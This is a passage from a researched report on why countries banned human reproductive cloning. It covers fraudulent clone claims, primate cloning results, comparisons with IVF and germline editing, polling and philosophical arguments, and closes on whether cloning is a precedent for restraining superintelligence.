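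Opponents of research cloning may not have regretted the failure. Spain had warned that a partial ban would encourage countries to legalise research cloning, and governments that believed this, like the anti-abortion lobby in Congress, preferred no treaty to a narrow one. The governments that lost out were those that mainly wanted to prevent the birth of a cloned child. Their original proposal had included penalties and monitoring, but the declaration left enforcement entirely to national law. UNESCO later reopened the question of a treaty.

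## Whether the bans explain why no cloned child has been born

As of December 2026, nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born. The bans may be the reason. It is also possible that cloning a person was too difficult, that too few people wanted it, or that the scientists able to do it refused.

Technical difficulty largely explains why no cloned child was born before 2013. Until then, cloned human embryos usually stopped growing after a few cell divisions, and nobody had obtained stem cells from one. Any effect of the bans is easier to look for in the years since.

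### Unproven claims and a fraud

Several people said they had succeeded. Clonaid belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth. After the FDA investigated its West Virginia laboratory, the company moved to the Bahamas, and on 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims*, Clonaid's scientific director, Brigitte Boisselier, said that of ten women who had received cloned embryos, five had miscarried within three weeks, one had given birth to Eve, and four were still pregnant. That would have been a far higher pregnancy rate than the Roslin team achieved with adult cells, when only one of thirteen ewes became pregnant.

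A genetic test could have settled the matter in days. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, offered to arrange one, and Boisselier accepted, but Clonaid then said the parents had refused. PBS NewsHour's *Clonaid's Deadline Passes With No Proof of Human Clone* (2003) reports that Guillen gave up and could not rule out "an elaborate hoax". According to the Center for Public Integrity, the only evidence Clonaid offered was a photograph it gave to the Brazilian press. By 2004 Clonaid was claiming fourteen cloned children.

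Two fertility doctors, the Italian Severino Antinori and the American Panayiotis Zavos, announced a joint plan to clone babies in 2001. They fell out in April 2002, after Antinori claimed that three women were pregnant with clones. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Zavos said Antinori had "no clones, no laboratory, no patients". That December Antinori predicted that the first clone would soon be born in Serbia, but he never produced a child.

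In 2009, Zavos told the Independent that he had cloned fourteen human embryos and transferred eleven of them to four women, none of whom had a viable pregnancy. *Fertility expert* (Connor, 2009) reports that a documentary film-maker had recorded the cloning, and that the laboratory was probably in a Middle Eastern country with no ban. The failure is at least believable. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* puts the success rate in animals at about 1 to 3 live births per hundred cloned embryos transferred. At that rate, eleven transfers would have had a 10% to 28% chance of producing at least one birth.

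The fabricated results of Hwang Woo Suk's South Korean team were more misleading, because they appeared in *Science*, a leading journal. In 2004 the team reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 it claimed to have made eleven more stem cell lines from only 185 eggs. The work was discredited by the end of 2005. For almost two years, legislators had good reason to think that scientists could make stem cells from cloned human embryos, although no one had done so.

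### What scientists have cloned since Dolly

In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon was the first to make stem cells from cloned human embryos, after years of work on monkeys that used more than 15,000 eggs. One change that helped was adding caffeine to the fluid in which the embryos grew. About one in five of the cloned embryos became blastocysts, according to The New Atlantis, compared with roughly half of embryos from ordinary IVF. The following year scientists did the same with cells from adults. In 2020 Lee, Lee and colleagues reported in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* that frozen eggs would also work, which makes it easier to gather enough of them. All these experiments were for stem cells, and none of the teams is known to have placed an embryo in a woman.

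Attempts to clone monkeys are the best guide to what would happen if someone tried to clone a child. The table lists the main attempts that used nuclear transfer from body cells.

| Year reported | Species | Cloned embryos transferred | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rhesus macaque | 67 | 0 |
| 2018 | Cynomolgus macaque | About 80 | 2 |
| 2019 | Cynomolgus macaque | 325 | 5 |
| 2024, usual method | Rhesus macaque | 484 | 1, which died within a day |
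| 2024, replacement placenta | Rhesus macaque | 11 | 1 |
| 2025 | Common marmoset | 55 | 0 |

The two births in 2018 were the first of their kind in a primate, but the donor cells came from a fetus. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, published in 2019, reports the cloning of a monkey that was already alive, which is closer to what people fear in humans. The work took 65 surrogate mothers, or thirteen for every birth. At that rate, a human attempt would be cruel and expensive, but not impossible for someone rich.

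The rhesus results are a reason not to apply those odds to humans. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to clone rhesus macaques using the same treatments that had worked in the closely related cynomolgus macaque. They transferred 484 embryos to 96 females, and the only infant born alive died within 23 hours.

Liao and colleagues traced much of the problem to the placenta. An embryo normally carries chemical marks on its DNA that silence one parent's copy of certain genes. Cloned embryos had lost many of these marks, and their placentas were overgrown and calcified. The team therefore took the inner cells of a cloned blastocyst, which form the body, and put them into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised blastocyst, which forms most of the placenta. They transferred eleven of these combined embryos into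 seven females, and one healthy male was born. He had lived for more than two years when the team wrote up its results. One survivor is too few to establish a success rate, and using the method in humans would use up a normally fertilised embryo for every cloned one.

The marmoset work shows that progress in one primate doesn't carry over easily to another. In *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues (2025) got stem cells from cloned marmoset embryos. But they got no births when they transferred 43 cloned embryos, or when they transferred 12 more made by a better method.

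### Greely's puzzle

People announced plans to clone a human when it was probably impossible, and stopped announcing them once it became more feasible. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, called this "a real mystery". He wrote that scientists had had solid proof for nearly seven years that human embryos could be cloned, and for two years that monkeys could, yet as far as he knew nobody had tried to make a cloned baby or even said that they meant to. Many countries had never banned it. There were still grieving parents who might want a copy of a dead child, ambitious young scientists, and billionaires openly seeking immortality.

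Greely's timing argument counts against the law as the main explanation. The laws had not changed much in two decades, and most were already in force when Zavos was giving press conferences, so they cannot easily explain a change in behaviour.

But a ban may deter people more once cloning a person is possible. Richard Seed and Clonaid risked little by announcing plans they couldn't carry out. A team that could clone a person would have more to lose, and announcing its plans would lead the authorities to it. Greely himself suggests that the prison sentence of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the gene-edited babies of 2018, may have frightened some imitators or made them more discreet.

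People may also be interested in cloning a child without announcing it. In July 2018 Bryan Bishop, a Bitcoin developer, sent the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein a proposal for a company to produce a "designer baby". *Bryan Bishop*, a page on the website Epstein Exposed that quotes emails released by the US Justice Department, says the proposal also mentioned "possibly a human clone, within 5 years". Epstein answered that he was willing to invest, and that the problem was "only if I am seen to lead". Bishop has said he never took any of Epstein's money. This is a single anecdote from a weak source, but in his reply Epstein worried about his reputation and did not mention the law.

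### Comparing places with and without a ban

No cloned child has been confirmed in places without a ban either, though one might expect some there if the bans were what prevented births. More than fifty countries had outlawed reproductive cloning by 2007, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, which left well over a hundred without a statute. More than half of the American states also had no statute in 2015.

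This comparison can't show that the bans had no effect, because the expected number of births was small everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any cloning laws five teams would have made a serious attempt since 2018, each with a 10% chance of a birth. There would still be a 59% chance that no cloned child had been born. The absence of cloned children is therefore weak evidence that the bans worked, and the comparison with countries that have no bans is equally weak evidence that they didn't.

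The two groups of countries also differ in their capacity to attempt cloning, which matters more than the difference in their laws. Most of the governments that legislated early had fertility clinics and well-equipped laboratories to regulate, while many countries without a statute had few people who could attempt the procedure. Some countries without a statute restricted cloning by other means. The *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), from UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, warns that a country missing from its list of national laws may rely on guidelines or on a treaty.

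The United States is the most useful comparison because it has both the skills and large areas without a cloning law. The 2013 breakthrough took place in Oregon, which had no such law, so Mitalipov's team could have attempted a pregnancy without breaking a state ban. The team chose not to. An attempt would still have carried some legal risk, because the FDA claimed that it needed the agency's permission. The American case therefore shows that a criminal ban was not necessary to stop the people best placed to try, but it doesn't show what they would have done with no regulator at all.

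Attempts are a better measure of the bans' effect than births, and those who claimed to be attempting cloning tended to go where the law was weaker. Clonaid left West Virginia for the Bahamas, and Zavos apparently worked in a country without a ban. If their accounts are even partly true, regulation drove would-be cloners away from the best laboratories and staff, which would have lowered their chances of success. But an unnamed laboratory abroad is also a convenient claim for someone with no results to show.

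### Weak demand and professional disapproval

Medicine has other solutions to most of the problems that cloning could solve. A couple who both carry a gene for a serious disease could avoid passing on the disease by cloning one of themselves, but The New Atlantis points out that they could also use a sperm or egg donor, or have their IVF embryos tested. The main remaining reason to clone is the wish to copy a particular person, but a clone would be a baby who would live a different life.

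Scientists also lost much of their reason to clone human embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells, and human versions followed a year later. These induced pluripotent stem cells match the patient, as cells from a cloned embryo would, but making them takes no eggs and destroys no embryos. This probably mattered for reproductive cloning too, because fewer laboratories were left practising the steps that it requires.

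Comparing cloning with germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes so that descendants inherit the change, suggests how much demand matters. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to correct disease-causing genes in embryos and argues that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. Editing faces legal barriers and has had its own scandal, yet a company is willing to argue for it in public, most likely because editing could prevent disease.

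The medical profession also put pressure on people who claimed to be cloning humans. In 2004 a journal withdrew a paper by Zavos that it had already accepted, after he announced that he had combined genetic material from dead people with cow eggs. *Zavos clone claims cause journal to ax paper* (Pilcher, 2004) reports that the editor was uneasy about how Zavos had portrayed the work. After Zavos's 2009 claim, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called reproductive cloning unacceptably dangerous and said it had seen no evidence that the claim was true, according to Scientific American's *Doctor attempts to clone people*.

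Scientists who cloned embryos for stem cells had a particular reason to avoid reproductive cloning. When Clonaid announced Eve, Robert Lanza, whose company was working on research cloning, predicted that Congress would respond with a ban or moratorium on his field. The most skilled people therefore had the most to lose from the birth of a cloned baby, which could have shut down their laboratories. Those eager to try, like Zavos and the Raëlians, had never shown that they could clone anything.

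This disapproval is hard to separate from the law. A ban gives a hospital or university another reason to refuse, and a scientist who wants to work abroad has to consider the rules there as well as at home. Still, the American profession condemned reproductive cloning even though no federal statute banned it. The poor odds, weak demand and reluctance of skilled people could explain why no cloned child has been born since 2018, even without the bans. The bans probably reduced the risk further, but nobody can say by how much.

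### How the rules changed after 2005

Later amendments mostly concerned research cloning. In December 2006, Australia's parliament replaced its full ban on cloning with a partial one that let scientists create cloned embryos under licence. Growing any embryo outside the body for more than fourteen days carried up to ten years in prison. The maximum sentence for placing a cloned embryo in a person or an animal stayed at fifteen years.

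Britain repealed its 2001 Act in 2008 and moved the prohibition into its main embryo law. Clinics may now place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, which generally means one made from an egg and sperm whose DNA nobody has altered. This rule excludes clones, so the law doesn't have to define them. The move also gave the licensing authority a single set of rules to enforce, as critics of the hurried 2001 bill had wanted.

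International efforts produced advice but no treaty. In November 2007 the United Nations University, a UN research body, published *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable?*, a report that favoured a binding global ban on reproductive cloning that let each country allow strictly controlled research. Brendan Tobin, one of its authors, said that without a ban it was "just a matter of time until cloned individuals share the planet" and governments should prepare to protect clones from discrimination. Nineteen years later there is still no global ban and no confirmed human clone. Tobin set no date, so he may yet be right, but his prediction relied on the assumption that somebody would clone a human where it was possible and legal.

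UNESCO's bioethics committee took up the report in 2008. Its working group of four had to decide whether enough had changed since the 2005 declaration to justify a new attempt. The group concluded that a non-binding declaration was "not sufficient" and that the aim should be a convention against reproductive cloning, handled separately from research on embryos and stem cells. France and Germany had proposed something similar in 2001. The group's main new argument was that science was making the old technical distinctions obsolete. But countries that objected to research cloning on moral grounds had no more reason than before to accept a separate treaty, and UNESCO never adopted one.

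### Reprogrammed cells and older definitions

The technical change that worried UNESCO was cellular reprogramming, the method used to make induced pluripotent stem cells. A scientist takes a specialised cell, such as a skin cell, and switches on a few genes that are normally active in embryos. The cell is then no longer specialised and can grow into any tissue in the body. It can't become a baby on its own because it doesn't form a working placenta.

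A scientist could in principle get round this by putting reprogrammed cells inside an embryo that supplies only the placenta, much as Liao and colleagues did with cells from cloned monkey embryos. Biologists have produced live mice in roughly this way. A child born by this method would be a near-copy of whoever donated the skin cell, although nobody had transferred a nucleus into an egg. California's original definition of cloning would not cover the method, because it included only nuclear transfer. The criminal ban in Japan's 2000 Act, which lists particular kinds of embryo, probably wouldn't cover it either. Laws that ban making a genetic copy by any method, like Canada's or Australia's, are more likely to apply, though a defendant might dispute whether such a construction counts as an embryo.

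Reprogramming might also let scientists make both eggs and sperm from one person's skin cells. UNESCO's working group cited this as another way the boundaries were blurring. A child conceived from such an egg and sperm would have only one genetic parent but would not be a clone, because each egg and sperm gets a different mix of the parent's genes.

There have been two main proposals for wording that would last. Biopolitical Times' *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes one from a group led by Bernard Lo, who chaired a standards committee for California's stem cell programme. Lo's group would prohibit placing in any womb, human or animal, a "totipotent entity" (one able to develop into a complete organism) that is genetically nearly identical to a present or past human being. This wording avoids the word "embryo". The group also wanted the ban to last until there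 was both good evidence of safety and public agreement to lift it, so that cloning would not become legal because a legislature had failed to renew a ban.

UNESCO's working group preferred to define reproductive cloning as manipulating a human embryo and then implanting it, outside well-regulated IVF. This definition covers splitting and reprogramming as well as nuclear transfer, but it is too broad because, read literally, it would include implanting a gene-edited embryo that is not a genetic copy of anyone. Lo's wording is better because it keeps the genetic resemblance that distinguishes cloning.

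Embryo models raise a harder question for any of these laws. They are clusters of stem cells that organise themselves and behave for several days like an embryo settling into the womb. McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, points out that no American law specifies when such a model counts as an embryo. If scientists made one from an adult's reprogrammed cells, it would share that adult's genes. Under Lo's definition, the legality of implanting it would depend on whether it could develop into a complete organism, and the obvious way to test that would be to implant it.

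### Cloning proposals in 2026

Some recent claims of cloning raise no legal problem. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself as a newborn, but he had only created induced pluripotent stem cells (Landymore 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*).

A Californian startup, R3 Bio, came closer to testing the bans. In March, Mullin (2026) reported in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* that the company wanted to grow sets of organs without a brain, and eventually to make human versions as a source of tissue and organs. A week later, MIT Technology Review reported that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for ageing people. According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, the company denied that it intended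 to create human clones, but a co-founder said its team reserved the right to discuss such ideas hypothetically. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) quotes a statement on R3 Bio's website that the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates.

Jose Cibelli, one of the first to try to clone human embryos for stem cells, told MIT Technology Review that such a plan faced many barriers, including the law and safety. Artificial wombs are still science fiction, so someone would also have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus.

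In Britain, a doctor who placed a cloned embryo in a woman for this purpose would commit a crime whether or not the resulting body had a brain. The law elsewhere is less clear. The Council of Europe's protocol lets each state define "human being", so a government could argue that a body without a brain did not qualify. In an American state without a cloning law, the main legal obstacle would be the FDA's disputed claim of authority over cloning.

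## Which conditions made the bans possible

By 2007 more than fifty countries had outlawed human reproductive cloning, although nobody had cloned a human. Three related technologies help explain why that was possible. Research cloning used the same technique but divided legislatures. IVF met similar condemnation a generation earlier, yet no country banned it in advance. Many countries had prohibited germline editing, but a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, did it anyway in 2018.

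### Reproductive and research cloning in the same parliaments

Australia, Britain and Japan came to allow supervised research cloning while keeping long prison sentences for implanting a cloned embryo. Australia's parliament had at first set equal penalties for both.

Reproductive and research cloning begin with the same nuclear transfer, and Dolly drew attention to both, so neither the technique nor the publicity can explain why the same politicians treated them differently. The remaining differences are that research cloning might lead to treatments, which gave patients, scientists and companies reasons to defend it, and that it produces no child who could be born ill.

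These two differences always occur together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. But many opponents of cloning thought research cloning was worse than reproductive cloning, because it destroys embryos. The hope of treatments seems to have protected research cloning, even though the treatments were still unproven.

American opinion followed a similar pattern. In a Gallup poll, 8% favoured cloning intended to result in the birth of a human being, 34% favoured cloning embryos for medical research, and 59% favoured cloning organs for transplants.

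### IVF before and after the first birth

In the early 1970s Leon Kass, an American physician and philosopher, argued that attempting IVF would be an unethical experiment on the future child, because nobody could know whether the baby would be healthy. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission later made much the same argument against cloning. But Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in 1978, before any country had legislated on IVF, and this weakened the safety argument in a way no animal experiment could have. There was still no legislation on IVF in any country when the Warnock committee began work four years later.

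Some opposition to IVF continued, and the public's letters to the Warnock committee were mostly hostile, but the committee readily accepted the technique. IVF now accounts for roughly half a million births a year. According to Gallup, Americans widely consider it morally acceptable but are divided over destroying frozen embryos left over from treatment, which 49% find acceptable and 43% find wrong.

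Widespread condemnation of IVF was not enough to produce a ban, and it faded once the technology worked. Opinion on cloning could change in the same way after a healthy birth. However, many infertile couples wanted IVF and could argue for it, and cloning would have far fewer such advocates.

### Germline editing and He Jiankui

Many governments had restricted germline editing before anyone used it to produce a child. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries. Twenty-five banned germline editing by law, and four, including China, banned it through guidelines. Nine had ambiguous rules, and one restricted it without banning it.

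In late 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had changed the CCR5 gene to stop the children from inheriting their father's HIV infection, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. His work led to three births in all.

Chinese guidelines prohibited this. They barred anyone from implanting a genetically modified research embryo in a human or an animal for reproduction, and left the review of projects to an ethics committee at each researcher's own institution (Library of Congress, 2018). The same ministerial rules prohibited reproductive cloning. They carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted He of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. Two of his associates also went to prison, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*.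 A commentary published by The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, called it "ridiculous" to reduce the scandal to a case of unlicensed medicine.

Experts were also less united on germline editing than they had been on reproductive cloning. Almost no respectable body wanted anyone to clone a child, whereas a scientist who edited an embryo in 2018 could expect to be condemned for acting too early. In 2002 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had recommended banning reproductive cloning. In 2017 the academies recommended permitting trials of germline editing to prevent severe inherited diseases, under strict regulation. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* reports that Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepted the practice in some circumstances in 2018. Even after He's announcement, the organisers of an international summit on genome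 editing said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials, although other leading scientists called for a moratorium.

The only known breach involved embryo editing and happened in a country that relied on guidelines, which fits the idea that criminal penalties deter people. But it is a single case, and editing is also easier to attempt than cloning, because it starts with ordinary IVF embryos and so avoids the large losses of eggs and embryos in nuclear transfer.

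### China's new crime

China responded by adding Article 336a to its Criminal Law. In the National People's Congress's official translation, the article punishes anyone who implants a "gene-edited or cloned human embryo" in a human or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a human. Offenders face up to three years in prison and a fine if the circumstances are "serious", and three to seven years in prison if they are "especially serious". According to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*, legislators adopted the change on 26 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021.

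The offence covers reproductive cloning by name, but it is a partial ban because it doesn't punish a scientist for creating a cloned embryo. The article does not define "cloned", and a court can convict only if it finds that the circumstances were serious. The maximum sentence is seven years, lower than the ten years that Article 336 allows for an unlicensed practitioner who seriously harms a patient.

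Ye's *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* attributes the new crime to the He case. China gave its ban on cloning criminal force almost 24 years after the news of Dolly, because of a scandal over a different technology, gene editing. A later Chinese ethics guideline declared any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (2024).

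### Seven candidate conditions

The table compares the four technologies on seven conditions that might explain why legislatures could ban reproductive cloning.

| Condition | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | IVF before 1978 | Germline editing in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few who would lose money | Yes | No | Yes, but many wanted it | Partly |
| Agreement on the verdict | Nearly complete | No | No | Weakening among experts |
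| Clear danger to the child | Yes | No child | Feared | Yes |
| One identifiable act to forbid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An existing regulator | In some countries | In some countries | None for embryos | In many countries |
| No military or strategic value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vivid event | Dolly | Dolly | None | None as prominent |
| Result | Widely banned | Not permitted in 17 of 30 countries surveyed | Not banned | Widely banned, but done once |

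Four cases are too few to measure how much each condition contributed, but they suggest that the first two mattered most.

The clearest difference between reproductive and research cloning is that few people stood to lose from a ban on reproductive cloning. In Washington, a large coalition defended research cloning, while even the biotechnology industry's trade group condemned reproductive cloning. IVF shows that we have to count more than financial losses. In the 1970s there was hardly an IVF industry to protect, but a ban would have denied infertile couples their chance to have a child.

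In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and concludes that the restriction on human cloning succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". Low demand is probably not the only reason no cloned child has been born, since technical difficulty and professional disapproval also played a part. It better explains why the bans were easy to pass. Still, Germany, Canada and France all prohibited research cloning when many scientists hoped to use it, so low demand is not strictly necessary for a ban.

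Because people agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, they could vote for the same law for different reasons. Some worried that cloned babies would be sick, and others thought cloning violated human dignity. But this agreement was not enough in Congress, which deadlocked, or at the United Nations, which failed to agree on a treaty. Nearly everyone in both places opposed reproductive cloning, yet many who also wanted to ban research cloning refused to ban reproductive cloning separately. To pass a ban, participants must also be willing to settle the question they agree on separately from related disputes.

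The danger to the child helped widen this agreement, because it gave people with no deeper objection a reason to support at least a temporary ban. It also made the case for a ban depend on the state of the technology. Germline editing was also dangerous, but expert bodies treated the danger as a problem that further research might solve.

Legislators could identify a single act to forbid in all four cases, so the existence of such an act can't explain why the results differed. A criminal law probably still needs one for people to be able to follow it. In most cloning statutes, legislators could name a step, such as placing the embryo in a womb, that no laboratory would take by accident.

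An existing regulator makes a ban easier to enforce, but it can also make legislators feel that they don't need one. Britain's licensing authority knew which laboratories held embryos, so it could enforce the rules. But ministers' confidence in its powers was one reason they waited until 2001 to ban reproductive cloning. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority gave senators a reason to wait.

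None of the four technologies had much military value, so comparing them can't show whether this helped make the bans possible. Some evidence comes from the international protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Sandberg describes. The United Nations issued it in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. Governments can therefore sometimes give up a weapon in advance, but their interest in this one seems to have been low, and they have since developed other devices that dazzle people.

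Dramatic events mostly affected when countries acted. The cloning of Dolly the sheep prompted many governments to act, as He Jiankui's gene-edited babies later prompted China's. But six of the thirty countries in the 2004 survey already had relevant statutes before Dolly, and the US Congress passed no ban even after Dolly, Richard Seed's announcement that he would clone humans, and the Raëlians' claim that they had done so.

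### Kass's argument from repugnance

The best-known defence of the widespread reaction against cloning is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1997). Kass acknowledged that people often struggle to say exactly what is wrong with cloning but denied that this discredits their reaction. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully articulate. His examples included consensual incest between father and daughter, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He said that few people could give a complete argument against these and that nobody thinks their revulsion is suspect for that reason.

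The examples show that a moral judgement can be sound before anyone has fully justified it, but Kass chose cases where nearly everyone already agrees with the verdict, so they don't show that repugnance is generally reliable. IVF is a harder case for him, since much of the unease about it disappeared as people met the children. Kass anticipated this reply. He feared that people would lose feelings they ought to keep, and quoted the remark by Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov that "man gets used to everything". That may be true, but then neither lasting nor fading disgust could count as evidence against his view.

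Critics call this kind of argument the "yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports that academics were still attacking it more than a decade later. Kass became the head of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. His aims went beyond cloning. In testimony that includes the essay *Preventing a Brave New World*, he supported a full ban partly because it would give society "for the first time some control" over biotechnology. He might have settled for a much weaker measure if he had only wanted to protect children from a risky procedure.

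### How stable the public verdict has been

Gallup has asked Americans about the morality of cloning humans since 2001.

| Year | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 88% |
| 2006 | 8% | 88% |
| 2010 | 9% | 88% |
| 2015 | 15% | 81% |
| 2018 | 16% | 81% |
| 2022 | 11% | 85% |
| 2026 | 9% | 86% |

People also agreed regardless of how important religion was to them. In Gallup's 2001 poll, cited by the Center for Genetics and Society, more than 80% opposed human cloning, both among those who said religion was very important to them and among those who did not. Views on cloning animals depended much more on religion. Some liberals also opposed human cloning. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*, critics in the 1970s included James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the liberal constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe.

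For a while the taboo seemed to be weakening. The Washington Times (2015) suggested that human cloning and polygamy might be the next practices to gain acceptance, because approval of both had roughly doubled since 2003. The rise in approval of human cloning stopped in 2018 and then mostly reversed. Approval of cloning animals also fell, from 40% in 2018 to 27% in 2026, so the reversal may reflect a wider change in attitudes.

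In January 2003, Gallup found that 86% of Americans thought cloning intended to produce a human birth should be illegal, which is a separate question from whether it is wrong. This opinion is unusually stable, but it hasn't been tested by the birth of a healthy cloned child or by a large group of people who want one. Opinion on IVF was tested in both ways, and it changed.

### Whether the bans had good reasons

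The British philosopher John Harris argued that governments and international bodies had condemned cloning without giving reasons that could justify a ban. He mainly objected to the appeal to human dignity. Identical twins share their genes, and nobody thinks that either twin lacks dignity or has been wronged. If having a genetic double is harmless, opponents have to explain what is wrong with creating one on purpose.

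Several philosophers tried to explain why human reproductive cloning is wrong. Jürgen Habermas argued that people can meet as moral equals only if part of each person has grown without anyone designing it. John Finnis, a Catholic natural law philosopher, thought that making a child as a product puts the maker above the child. Michael Sandel didn't think a clone would lose any autonomy, but he worried that parents would stop seeing life as a gift.

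One difficulty is that many of these arguments seem to apply to ordinary parenthood too. Couples often have children for their own purposes, such as company or an heir, and no child consents to being born. The objections look strongest when parents also alter or select genes, and are weaker against a plain copy, which involves no improvement and might be the only way for a bereaved couple to have another genetically related child.

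A consistent critic can then either accept cloning once it is safe or conclude that creating people is questionable however it happens, as the French writer Marie Huot did in 1892 when she called people who knowingly had children criminals. Few legislators would accept that conclusion. They could reply that cloning gives parents a degree of control that ordinary parents don't have, but then they would need to say how much control is too much, since parents already choose sperm donors and test embryos.

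Harris's criticism applies better to laws based on dignity than to those based on safety. The danger to the child was a clear reason for at least a temporary ban. That reason still applied in 2024, when scientists reported that nearly all the rhesus monkeys they had tried to clone had died before or soon after birth.

Defenders of reproductive cloning have spent much more effort answering objections than showing that simply copying a person would bring large benefits. This helps to explain why weak arguments for the bans were enough, since legislators rarely have to defend a prohibition in detail when hardly anyone is asking them to lift it.

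### Whether cloning was a resisted temptation

AI Impacts, a research group, collects cases that might help to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI could affect its development. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines such a case as one where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. This excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product and one that holds back only to protect itself.

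AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power could have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year in some countries, and could have saved thousands of lives.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have been worth trillions of dollars during the Covid pandemic.

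Human cloning isn't on the list, although the group names "genetic engineering of humans" as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated.

Reproductive cloning probably fails the first part of the test. If a thousand customers a year each paid $200,000 for a clone (both numbers are invented), revenue would be $200 million, a fifth of the lowest estimate for nuclear power, and a clinic would first have to pay for years of failed attempts. Fame might have tempted an ambitious scientist, as it may have tempted He Jiankui, but it is a much smaller incentive than the ones that AI Impacts studies.

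The second part is also doubtful. Some scientists refused because they thought cloning would harm the child. Others had a selfish reason as well, since the birth of a clone could have led politicians to shut down their stem cell research.

Full bans, which cover research cloning as well as reproductive cloning, are a closer precedent for banning superintelligence because the countries that passed them gave up something that scientists and companies valued. They did so mainly to protect embryos. How much they gave up is uncertain, because the hoped-for treatments were speculative and reprogrammed adult cells later offered many of the same benefits. Australia's experience suggests that full bans are harder to maintain, since its parliament abandoned the full ban after four years but kept the ban on reproductive cloning.

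### Lessons from stronger temptations

People have sometimes resisted technologies more tempting than human reproductive cloning. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the three cases the project investigated and argues that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. This weakens the claim that a restriction can succeed only when nobody wants the technology.

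Scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is at an early stage. Geoengineering might cost a thousandth of what it would save, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Such a taboo can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. A similar taboo among the few scientists skilled enough to attempt human cloning helped make the bans possible.

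Restricting the use of a technology can also stop people from improving it. Nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition started to push costs up and limit experiments with new designs. Opponents of geoengineering say it hasn't been shown to be safe, but they also oppose experiments that might show it is. The cloning bans did less to prevent improvement. They stopped attempts to start pregnancies with cloned embryos, but researchers kept working with animals and human embryos, and cloning techniques improved.

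Medical ethics boards tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for blocking one that would have saved lives. The first Covid challenge trial, for example, began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Any official asked to approve the first cloned pregnancy would face the same incentive, with much less to gain from approving it.

Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who would have received the benefits. A faster vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the public, but perhaps not to the company that ran the trial. Society may therefore forgo enormous benefits from a technology even though no particular actor was strongly tempted to pursue it. Who benefits also matters for cloning bans, because the people who gain from a technology are the ones likely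 to fight its prohibition.

### The technology completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that restraint can last indefinitely. In his technology completion conjecture, he proposes that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg quotes the 2009 version of the conjecture.

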